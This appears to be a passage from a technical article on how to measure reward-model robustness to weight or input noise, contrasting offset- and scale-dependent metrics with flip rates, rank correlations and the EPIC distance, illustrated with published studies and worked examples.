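For d = 2,048 and σ = 0.05, this ratio is about 905·|cos θ|. A pair flips in more than 2.3 percent of draws only if |cos θ| is below 0.0022, meaning the difference between the responses is almost exactly perpendicular to the head. If these differences pointed in random directions, the average flip rate would be 1.6 percent, and it should be lower in practice because training should align them with the head better than chance does. So a test that adds 5 percent noise to the head alone will make almost any reward model look stable.

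Noise in deeper layers changes h itself, and nothing guarantees that the two responses' representations will move together. For small noise, the gradient again gives an estimate. If θ_i is a weight, a_i its noise level and m the margin, then

s² ≈ Σ a_i² (∂m/∂θ_i)².

This takes one backward pass per pair, starting from the margin instead of from either score. The common shift drops out automatically.

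### What published tests cover

No one seems to have published a test that adds plain Gaussian noise to a trained reward model's weights and reports how often pairs flip, or any other measure that ignores the offset. Ono and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to a reward model's weights, but as a defence against reward hacking. Other work on "noisy rewards" perturbs the scores directly. For example, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward that guides a text generator. Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a signal-to-noise ratio for each prompt that ignores the offset, but they assume Gaussian noise on the scores rather than deriving the noise from a change to the weights.

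*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, comes closest. One of its methods puts a Gaussian distribution on the weights of the linear head. The covariance of this distribution is H⁻¹, where

H = Σ (h_chosen − h_rejected)(h_chosen − h_rejected)ᵀ + λI,

the sum runs over the training pairs and λ is a positive constant. The noise is thus small in directions where the training pairs differed a lot, because the data constrain the head there. In a direction where no pair differed, the variance is 1/λ, as large as it was before training.

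The method then reports √(hᵀH⁻¹h) as the uncertainty of a score. If h has a large component that all responses to a prompt share, much of this uncertainty is about the offset, which the pairs can't determine. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident only when the intervals around the two scores do not overlap. In the earlier example, the standard deviation is 1.0 for each score and 0.1 for the margin. If each interval extends one standard deviation either way, the intervals overlap until the margin exceeds 2.0, which is 20 times its own standard deviation. Replacing h with h_A − h_B in the formula would give the uncertainty of the margin.

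*RewardUQ* does deal with the offset for another method, an ensemble of small networks that each compute a score from h. It adds a penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)² during training, which pulls all members' scores towards zero. Without the penalty, members that agree on every margin could still differ by large constants, making the ensemble appear uncertain. Across language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, no method was best everywhere, and the choice of starting model was one of the strongest influences on the results. *RewardUQ* does not report a flip rate under noise.

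### Dropout and retraining

Dropout adds noise proportional to each weight if it is left on while the model scores responses. Suppose dropout sets each entry of h to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. On the head, this is equivalent to multiplying each weight by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(p/(1 − p)). A dropout probability of 2 percent therefore corresponds to noise of about 14 percent on each weight. Software normally draws a new pattern of zeros for every response, so the common shift doesn't cancel and the margin looks less stable than it would under one disturbed network. To imitate weight noise, an experimenter has to use the same pattern for both responses.

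Retraining measures how much the scores depend on random details of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. It only produces weights that fit the preference data, while Gaussian noise moves the weights in arbitrary directions, including many that training would never take. The two methods can therefore easily give different results. For example, a model may be fragile under random noise even though every retrained version ranks responses the same way.

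Banerjee and Gopalan made an early attempt to measure this variation without retraining the whole model each time. They trained one reward model on about 50,000 pairs until its loss reached 0.3, froze everything below the head, and then trained ten heads in parallel. On each of four test sets, the median variance of a preferred response's score across the ten heads was above 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation above 1.7. Ten complete retrainings would probably have differed more, since the heads all took the same h as input.

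Much of that variance could be common shift. Each training step moves a head along the differences between paired responses, so the head stays close to its random starting values in directions where those differences are small. Banerjee and Gopalan recognized this problem and also plotted the variance of the margins, which was not zero, so the heads differ by more than a constant. But two heads whose scores differ only by a factor of 2 would have different margins and still prefer the same response in every pair, so the plot doesn't show how often the ten heads preferred different responses.

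They then used the score variance in training, penalizing a small language model, GPT-2, more heavily for drifting towards responses on which the heads disagreed. Policies trained this way averaged 0.22 on a separate reward model's scale, with a variance of 0.012 between policies. Ordinary PPO reached 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, and untrained GPT-2 scored 0.19. The new method therefore gave more consistent results than PPO, but only a fifth of the improvement over untrained GPT-2. The theory behind the method assumes that errors in different responses' scores are independent, which is unlikely for heads that share one h. If the errors were mostly common shift, part of the added penalty was for disagreement that doesn't affect how responses compare.

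### Averaging several reward models

If training leaves random variation in the weights, averaging several runs should remove some of it. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned up to ten reward models from the same pre-trained language model, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout probabilities, and averaged their weights into a single network. If each run's weights were a common centre plus an independent deviation, averaging six runs would shrink the deviation by a factor of √6, about 2.4. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than one model, whereas averaging the six models' scores requires running all six.

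Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, because their corresponding hidden units compute different things. Averaging works here because the runs share their pre-training and their weights stay close together. Ramé and colleagues found that when they interpolated the weights of two such runs, the resulting network's accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two runs' accuracies, taken in the same proportions.

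The gain in accuracy was less than one percentage point on 92,000 pairs of summaries from language models that had not supplied the training data. Weight averaging had a clearer advantage when Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels. The averaged network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, and it was more accurate on new data. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model. If a run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the runs' scores scales that feature's contribution by p, but averaging their weights scales it by p², because both layers must have learned it. With weight averaging, a feature that nine runs in ten learn keeps 81 percent of its strength instead of 90, and a feature that one run in ten learns, perhaps by memorizing a wrong label, keeps 1 percent instead of 10.

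The largest improvements appeared in reinforcement learning. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The judge was a language model that had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the figure measures agreement with that labeller, not with people. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in quality but did not raise its peak.

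Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging makes the score smoother, so that small changes to the input change the reward less, but they did not measure this or add noise to the averaged weights. Averaging removes deviations that differ between training runs, but this does not by itself make the resulting network less sensitive to a new disturbance. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the runs share, so if every reward model scores long summaries too highly, the averaged model will too.

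## How a large average reward hides the effect of noise

The result of a noise test can be reported as a percentage change in the scores, usually relative to the average score. In a reward model trained on pairs, that average contains an arbitrary offset, so the same change looks tiny if the average is large and enormous if it is close to zero.

### Dividing by an arbitrary mean

Suppose three reward models score the same three responses to one prompt. Model B's scores are model A's plus 100. Model C's scores are much further apart than those of A or B. In all three models, noise moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.5.

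| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.0, 0.4, 1.0 | 100.0, 100.4, 101.0 | −10.0, 0.1, 10.0 |
| Mean score | 0.47 | 100.47 | 0.03 |
| Noise as a percentage of the mean | 107% | 0.5% | 1,500% |
| Chance that the closest pair flips | 29% | 29% | Practically 0 |
| Chance that a different response comes top | 23% | 23% | Practically 0 |

The closest pair in A and B has a margin of 0.4. Two independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 give the margin a standard deviation s of 0.5·√2, about 0.71, so the flip probability is Φ(−0.4/0.71), or 0.29. The offset of 100 does not affect this calculation. Noise of this size leaves the decisions of A and B unchanged equally often, and only C's decisions are safe from it. Judged by the percentages alone, B would seem very robust, A poor and C useless.

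The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, has the same fault. It suits quantities with a true zero, such as mass, but makes little sense for temperatures in Celsius, where an error of one degree is 5 percent at 20 °C, 100 percent at 1 °C and undefined at 0 °C. Reward scores also lack a true zero. If an experimenter scores each model's top response many times under noise, the coefficient of variation is 0.5 percent for model B and 50 percent for model A.

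The opposite error, false fragility, is just as easy to make because developers often centre scores around zero before reinforcement learning. Averaging the percentage changes of individual responses makes the error worse. With the same noise, a response with a clean score of 0.001 changes by about 40,000 percent on average, so one such response among a thousand adds about 40 percentage points to the reported average.

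### A change of batch size

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, by Nathan Lambert, documents a real case in which the average score stayed almost the same while decisions changed. Nobody had added noise on purpose. A user of the RewardBench software had noticed that one model's results depended on the batch size, the number of texts that the network processes at once. The model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, agreed with the labels in UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked responses, on 42.9 percent of pairs at batch size 1 and on 48.0 percent at batch size 3. (It is a "cost" model, meant to give harmful responses higher scores, which may help to explain why it agreed with the labels less than half the time.)

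Lambert reran the test on 985 pairs, first with the original settings.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of chosen responses | 2.6370 | 2.6371 |
| Mean score of rejected responses | 2.7235 | 2.7238 |
| Mean margin | −0.0865 | −0.0867 |
| Agreement with the labels | 43.1% | 47.7% |

The mean score of the chosen responses rose by only 0.003 percent, but agreement rose by 45 pairs, so at least 45 decisions changed. The mean margin fell slightly, although agreement improved.

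The offset only partly explains why the effect of noise looks small. Comparing means also lets increases and decreases in reward cancel, so even the absolute change in the mean, 0.0001, looks negligible.

Many more decisions improved than worsened, which is also odd, because random noise on margins that cluster around zero should do about as much harm as good. Exact ties are one possible explanation. If the software cuts off two texts before the point where they differ, the network receives identical inputs and should score them equally at batch size 1. A program that checks whether the chosen response scores higher would count each tie as a disagreement. At larger batch sizes, tiny numerical differences would break the ties, about half of them in favour of the chosen response. The published averages are compatible with this explanation but can't confirm it.

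Lambert then changed how the software truncated and padded texts, and the variation shrank. The table shows later runs, including two other models.

| Model | Mean margin at batch size 1 | Agreement at batch sizes 1, 5 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger reward model | 2.64 | 76.4%, 77.1%, 77.6% |
| OpenAssistant's oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.82 | 59.0%, 59.9%, 60.0% |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, correct chat template | −0.16 | 45.2%, 45.6%, 46.1% |
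| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, wrong chat template | −0.09 | 46.6%, 46.7%, 46.5% |

These numbers give little support to the idea, which Interconnects suggests and which is plausible, that models with larger mean margins should be less sensitive to this kind of noise. The stronger model's mean margin was more than 16 times that of the beaver model with the correct template, but its agreement changed by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the beaver model. Whether a pair flips depends on its own margin, and a model with a mean margin of 2.64 can still have many pairs near zero. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in the change in agreement, so the two models' total numbers of flips may differ more than these changes do.

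The size of the shift in the mean score did not indicate how much agreement changed. At batch size 1, correcting the chat template, the markup that separates the prompt from the response, raised the beaver model's mean score for chosen responses from 2.68 to 3.61 (35 percent) and lowered agreement by 1.4 points. In the original test, the same mean changed by only 0.003 percent, while agreement changed by 4.6 points.

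Most of the causes that Lambert found are faults in software or settings:

- For DeBERTa, a family of networks different from beaver's, five identical copies of a text in one batch received scores between −1.98 and −2.74. A model that handled batches properly gave all five copies −1.1133.
- Truncation sometimes removed the end of a text, including the end marker at which the reward model should produce its score.
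- Padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length, could affect where the software read the score.
- Many published reward models had more than one output, although most need exactly one.

A developer can correct these faults, and they are not evidence of how stable the model's learned preferences are. Rounding is harder to remove. In 16-bit arithmetic, a different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so change the rounding. Interconnects links the problem to rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other networks use to encode the order of tokens. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the problem but did not solve it, and Lambert expects an error of 1 to 3 percent in most accuracy results. Of all the causes, rounding is most like the small random noise added in a deliberate test.

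### Offsets that differ between prompts

Subtracting the overall mean from every score would make the scores of models A and B identical. But real test sets contain many prompts, each with its own offset. These offsets can make a noisy model look stable even when the overall mean is zero.

A common check is to plot the noisy scores against the clean ones and compute their correlation. Suppose the average score differs between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and responses to the same prompt differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. This second number is the within-prompt spread. Independent noise then adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. Because the noise is independent of the clean score, the correlation is the square root of the clean variance divided by the noisy variance:

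all prompts together: √((3² + 0.5²) / (3² + 0.5² + 0.5²)) = √(9.25 / 9.5) ≈ 0.99

within one prompt: √(0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²)) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

If the scores and the noise are both Gaussian, the noise flips the order of a quarter of all pairs within a prompt, even though the high pooled correlation makes it look nearly harmless. (The flip probability for a random pair is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, and arccos(0.71) is about 45 degrees out of 180.) Raising the spread between prompts from 3 to 10 lifts the pooled correlation to 0.999 but does not reduce the number of flipped pairs.

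The pooled correlation is high because it mostly measures whether prompts that scored high without noise still score high with it. This is irrelevant when the scores are used to compare responses to the same prompt. Dividing the noise by the standard deviation of all scores also understates its effect on these comparisons. In the example, the noise is 16 percent of the overall standard deviation but 100 percent of the spread within a prompt.

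Pooled correlation can also exaggerate the damage from noise. Weight noise may shift all the scores for one prompt by the same amount, with a different amount for each prompt. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 and nothing else changes, the pooled correlation in the example drops to 0.71, but no two responses to the same prompt change order.

The RewardBench results don't show how much rewards varied between prompts. The beaver model's rewards for the chosen responses had a standard deviation of about 3.2, but each prompt had only one chosen response, so this figure mixes differences between prompts with differences in how the model rated the responses. The standard deviation of the margins would have helped separate the two, because each prompt's offset cancels in its margin.

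### Changes of scale

Reporting the absolute change in the scores avoids the offset problem, but the result then depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score of model A gives the responses 0.0, 0.8 and 2.0. The same noise on the model's inputs or weights now moves each score by 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the doubled model looks twice as sensitive. But the margin of the closest pair has doubled too, so its flip probability is still 0.29.

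Doubling the rewards leaves the noise at 107 percent of the mean, because both double, but adding a large enough constant to every reward can make that percentage as small as one likes. Reporting both figures doesn't help, because a change of scale still distorts the other figure.

Scale can differ between two checkpoints of the same model as well as between models. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, followed reward models through one pass over their training data. The length of the linear head u stayed close to its starting value of 1. The difference between the two hidden representations, h_chosen − h_rejected, grew longer on average, and its length varied increasingly between pairs. A longer difference vector allows a larger margin, but it also makes the margin change more when noise is added to the head.

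A late checkpoint would therefore show larger absolute changes in reward than an early one under the same noise. If its margins had grown by the same factor, its decisions would be just as stable as the early checkpoint's.

### Training rewards to sum to zero

Hong and colleagues connect this growth to a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. The score equals ‖u‖ ‖h‖ cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between u and h. They argue that the Bradley–Terry loss makes the lengths of the hidden representations vary too much, and that this excessive dispersion is the main reason why reward models overfit. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

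λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²,

where the average covers chosen and rejected responses alike and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty settles the free offset by pulling the average score towards zero.

This penalty only weakly constrains the individual scores. A batch with scores of −1,000 and 1,000 incurs no penalty. Neither does a batch in which one prompt's scores are all 5 too high and another's are all 5 too low. The penalty that *RewardUQ* applies to its ensemble squares the sum for each pair separately, so it would penalize both prompts in the second case.

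Hong and colleagues' explanation of how the penalty affects extreme scores doesn't quite fit the penalty's definition. They state a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would pull hardest on outliers, but that is the gradient of a penalty on the average of the squared scores. Their penalty is the square of the average, which pushes every score in the batch equally hard in the same direction, so it can restrain outliers only indirectly. The evidence that dispersion is the cause is also inconclusive. In their plots, the length of h ranges from about 174 to 186 for one model and from about 90.75 to 92.75 for another. At a fixed angle, making h 7 percent longer changes the score by only 7 percent, so the dispersion may be more a symptom than a cause.

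The penalty did modestly improve accuracy in their experiments. They trained four language models of one to three billion parameters on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, using ArmoRM, another reward model, in place of human judgement. They then tested each reward model on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. The penalized version matched ArmoRM's preferences better than the ordinary one in 15 of 16 comparisons. When both the prompts and the models writing the responses were new, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.587 to 0.611 for Qwen2.5-3B and by less than 0.001 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

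Two other losses that depend on the offset did worse than the ordinary loss in all 16 comparisons. One separately rewards a positive score for the chosen response and a negative score for the rejected one. The other divides each margin by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²). Adding a large constant to both scores shrinks this ratio towards zero, so the loss has the same flaw as the percentage report. The ratio also can't exceed √2, which limits the model's confidence in any preference to about 80 percent. Fixing the zero point of the scores is therefore not enough by itself to make a reward model more accurate.

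Hong and colleagues ran a larger test with Llama-3.1-8B on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. They describe the hard pairs as differing only subtly. The row with λ = 0 shows a published Skywork model trained on the same preference data without the penalty.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
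| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues put more weight on the hard pairs because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on them best predicted how well a trained policy performed, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it. The model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same as the Skywork model, so other differences in training probably don't explain the shift.

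They also trained a small language model against the Skywork model and another against the version with λ = 0.001. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the win rate after correcting for length was 8.41 percent with the Skywork model and 9.02 percent with the λ = 0.001 version, which led to answers 39 percent shorter. The 7 percent increase in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. The training algorithm, RLOO, sampled two responses per prompt and used each one's reward as the baseline for the other. Any offset common to the two responses cancels exactly, so the improvement can't come from a better-placed zero and must come from other changes that the penalty made to the scores.

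Measuring the effect of noise as a percentage of the mean reward would be misleading for these two models. During this training, rewards ran from about −11 to −5 with the Skywork model and from about −1 to 1 with the penalized one. A noise-induced change of 0.1 is a little over 1 percent of a mean reward of −8 but 100 percent of a mean reward of 0.1, so the penalized model would look about 80 times as fragile, whatever its flip rate. Hong and colleagues did not measure flip rates under noise. They use "robustness" to mean accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

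### What centring removes

Centring the scores after training is simpler than the penalty because it doesn't alter the network. Subtracting one constant from all scores removes only the overall offset, while subtracting a separate constant for each prompt also removes the differences between prompts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes choosing a constant for each prompt so that its rewards average about zero, and suggests that this helps keep training stable across prompts.

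The result of a noise test can depend on whether the experimenter centres the clean and noisy scores separately. If noise shifts all of a prompt's scores together, subtracting the clean mean from both sets keeps that shift, while subtracting each set's own mean removes it. Removing the shift is appropriate for comparing responses to the same prompt, but it would hide a real problem from a developer who filters responses with a fixed threshold.

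Weight noise can shift the scores of a chosen and a rejected response together by much more than it changes the margin between them. In Hong and colleagues' plots for the Qwen2.5-3B reward model, hidden representations have lengths of around 180, while the difference between the two responses' representations has an average length below 40. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the head's weights would therefore typically move a score by about 1.8 and a margin by less than 0.4.

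When a prompt has few responses, subtracting their mean score also removes a little of the noise that does matter. If the noise is independent across n responses, the subtraction multiplies the standard deviation of each score's noise by √(1 − 1/n). With three responses, a standard deviation of 0.50 becomes 0.41. The noise in the margins between responses stays the same, because every score has the same mean subtracted from it.

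Centring of any form leaves the margin between two responses unchanged, so it doesn't affect how often pairs flip. It doesn't change the scale of the rewards either. Even after each prompt's mean is subtracted, a remaining noise of 0.4 could be harmless in a model whose rewards typically differ by 10 between responses, but could reverse many rankings in a model where they differ by 0.1.

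## Measures that do not depend on offset or scale

The change that noise causes in the scores depends on their offset when expressed as a percentage of the mean score, and on their scale when expressed as an absolute amount. Comparing the change with the differences in score between responses to the same prompt avoids both problems, as does looking only at the order of those responses. Each of these measures still misses some effects of noise, so a noise test needs more than one.

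### Comparing noise with the gaps between scores

Let r_i be the clean score of response i to some prompt, and let d_i be the change that noise causes in it. The noise-to-spread ratio for that prompt is

q = SD(d_1, …, d_n) / SD(r_1, …, r_n),

where SD is the standard deviation. Standard deviations measure distance from the mean, so a shift common to all of the prompt's responses drops out. A change of scale multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor.

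The ratio q roughly indicates what fraction of pairs flip. If the scores and the noise are Gaussian and independent, the earlier formula for a random pair, arccos(ρ)/π, equals arctan(q)/π, which is about 3 percent for q = 0.1 and 15 percent for q = 0.5.

This link may not hold for real scores. Suppose nine good responses have scores close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one terrible response scores −10. The terrible response raises the overall spread to about 3.2, so noise of 0.1 gives a ratio of only 0.03, although it flips about a quarter of the pairs among the good responses. The ratio can also overstate the effect on rankings. If noise halves every gap between scores, no pair flips, but the ratio is 0.5.

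Averaging the ratio over prompts gives too much weight to prompts whose responses all score nearly the same, because dividing by such a small spread produces very large values. A safer method is to average each of the two variances over all prompts and draws, divide one average by the other, and take the square root.

The numerator should be the standard deviation of the change in reward, not the mean change, because increases and decreases cancel in a mean. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) tests a rule-based reward that scored correct states of a table about 0.20 higher than wrong ones. Renaming columns lowered the reward by 0.018 on average, about a tenth of that gap, and the paper concludes that such changes are too small to reverse many rankings. But the standard deviation of the change was 0.067, about a third of the gap, and 14.2 percent of examples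 lost more than 0.05. The conclusion was still correct in this case, since ranking accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

For a single pair, the corresponding measure is the margin divided by its noise,

z = |m| / s,

which the flip formula turns into a probability, Φ(−z). It identifies the comparisons at risk, whereas the noise-to-spread ratio only gives an average.

To summarize a whole test set, Shewale and colleagues divide s by the standard deviation of the margins, since s alone depends on each model's output scale. The standard deviation measures how much the margins vary, not how large they are, so this ratio can overstate the effect of noise. If a reward model scored every chosen response 4.9 to 5.1 above the rejected one, noise of 0.5 would be more than eight times the standard deviation of the margins but would practically never flip a pair. Dividing by the root-mean-square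 margin avoids the problem.

### Looking only at the order

The flip rate is the fraction of compared pairs whose order reverses. It depends only on the signs of the margins, so no order-preserving transformation changes it. Unlike the variation ratio, it compares noisy scores with clean ones. It also counts flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which offset each other in a change of accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives an example from label noise. Reward models trained on data with 10 percent of the labels swapped lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, but their flip rate was 11 percent.

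Counting how often noise flips a preference requires a rule for ties, which can be common. In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its ratings of videos as ordinary text on a scale from 1 to 5, and two thirds of the comparisons ended in a tie. If noise creates or breaks a tie, it makes sense to count half a flip, because a random choice between the tied responses would differ from the untied decision half the time.

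Rank correlations summarize all the responses to a prompt at once. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that flip, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties it equals 1 − 2F, where F is the flip rate over all pairs for that prompt, so it adds no new information. Spearman's ρ depends on how far each response moves in the ranking. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ(change in rank)² / (n(n² − 1)).

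One should calculate both within each prompt and then average, because pooling the prompts would bring back the differences in offset.

Spearman's correlation tends to be lower when there are few responses, even if the noise is the same. If the clean and noisy scores are Gaussian with a true correlation of 0.9, the expected value of Spearman's correlation is 0.78 for four responses and 0.88 for 32. The expected value of Kendall's τ is 0.71 in both cases, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of responses.

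### Four responses worked through

Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B, C and D clean scores of 2.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 4.2. After one draw of noise, the scores are 2.3, 2.4, 4.5 and 4.1.

The changes are 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 1.09, so the noise-to-spread ratio is 0.30/1.09, or about 0.28.

The change in a margin is the difference between two of these changes. Over the six pairs, the root-mean-square change in the margin is 0.30·√2, or 0.42, which can serve as an estimate of s. Dividing each margin by this estimate gives 0.47 for C and D, 1.18 for A and B, and at least 3.5 for the other four pairs. The flip formula gives C and D a 32 percent chance of reversing and A and B a 12 percent chance. In this draw, C and D reversed, and the margin between A and B shrank from 0.5 to 0.1.

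The ranks went from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 4, 3. One of the six pairs flipped, so the flip rate is 17 percent and Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The squared changes in rank add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

For comparison, the mean absolute change is 0.25 and the mean clean score is 3.175, so the mean relative change is 7.9 percent. The table shows how applying the same transformation to the clean and noisy scores affects each result.

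| Measure | Original scores | 100 added to every score | Every score cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-spread ratio | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Margin of A and B divided by its noise | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Flip rate | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean relative change | 7.9% | 0.24% | 23.7% |

In best-of-four selection, this noise would replace D with C as the chosen response. If the noise had swapped A and B instead, the flip rate and both rank correlations would be the same, but the choice would not change. A developer who uses best-of-n should therefore also measure how often the top response changes and how much clean score is lost when it does. The loss here is 0.2, or 0.18 times the within-prompt spread.

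### Rewards in sequential tasks

A robot or a game-playing agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) at every step, where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these rewards, with each one counting γ times as much as the one before. In this setting, two reward functions can differ by more than an offset and a scale and still favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Summed along a path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which the agent can't influence.

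Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance between reward functions that does not depend on shaping, offset or scale. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step removes any shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions. Raising Φ(s), for example, lowers R(s, a, s′) but raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance,

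D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. In a noise test, the two rewards would be the clean reward model and the disturbed one.

For a chatbot's reward model, which gives one score to a whole response, γ can be 0. The first step then subtracts the prompt's average score, so the EPIC distance becomes a correlation of scores centred within each prompt. Gleave and colleagues also show that if one skips this step and correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, a large enough potential on some of the starting states pushes the correlation towards 1, whatever the two rewards are. Large differences between prompts inflate a correlation pooled across prompts in the same way.

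Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze by measuring the distance between each learned reward and the true one, then training policies on the learned rewards. Rewards learned from numerical labels and from preference comparisons had distances of 0.036 and 0.069. Policies trained on them achieved average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to average returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

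They also prove that a small distance limits how much worse the resulting policy can be, but a large distance does not guarantee a bad policy. The limit is loose because it is proportional to 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 for γ = 0.99, and to a factor that grows if the sample rarely includes the transitions that the best policies make.

The choice of transitions can determine the result. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, 0.00005 on those from an expert and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. A noise test on the expert's transitions would likewise miss noise that creates a spuriously high reward somewhere the expert never goes.

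*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different objection, that the averages in the first step include impossible transitions, such as a jump across the maze. A learned reward had no training data for these transitions, so its values for them may be inaccurate. Under noise, part of the measured distance could come from changes in these values, which never affect an agent.

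### Which transformations leave a measure unchanged

In the table, "yes" means that a measure stays the same when one applies the transformation to both the clean and the noisy scores.

| Measure | Offset | Change of scale | Any order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change as a percentage of the mean score | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute change in the scores | Yes | No | No |
| Noise-to-spread ratio | Yes | Yes | No |
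| Margin divided by its noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flip rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spearman's and Kendall's correlations within a prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EPIC distance | Yes, and potential shaping | Yes | No |

The flip rate and the rank correlations suit best-of-n selection. But because they are invariant to more than offset and scale, they miss noise that distorts the sizes of the margins without changing their signs. That noise matters for PPO and GRPO.

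*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between clean and noisy advantages. If the algorithm centres the advantages within each group, as GRPO does, this equals the Pearson correlation of the scores within the prompt. In the four-response example, the Pearson correlation is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The paper applies the measure to corrupted verdicts from a judge model, not to noise on inputs or weights. On four data sets, at a corruption level of 0.20, the similarity was 3.0 to 7.0 percentage points higher for the paper's proposed reward than for a simpler score.

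### Ranking maths answers with parts missing

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used Spearman's correlation to find out which parts of the input a reward model relies on. They deleted or swapped text instead of adding random noise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each question in two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. A Skywork reward model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked the solutions before and after each edit.

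Deleting the question changed the ranking least. Deleting the first half of each solution lowered the correlation much more, and pairing the solutions with a different question also had a noticeable effect. With the question deleted, the correlation was higher for larger sets of solutions. Xu and colleagues interpret this as better consistency, but at least part of the increase probably occurs because Spearman's correlation depends on the number of responses.

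They also measured how the edits affected best-of-n selection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four maths benchmarks. The solutions in the Qwen columns came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and those in the Llama columns came from a Llama-3.2 model with one billion parameters.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Qwen, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama, outcome reward model, best of 8 | Llama, process reward model, best of 8 |
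|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Complete | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution deleted | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution deleted | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(The outcome reward model learned to judge complete solutions, the process reward model individual steps.)

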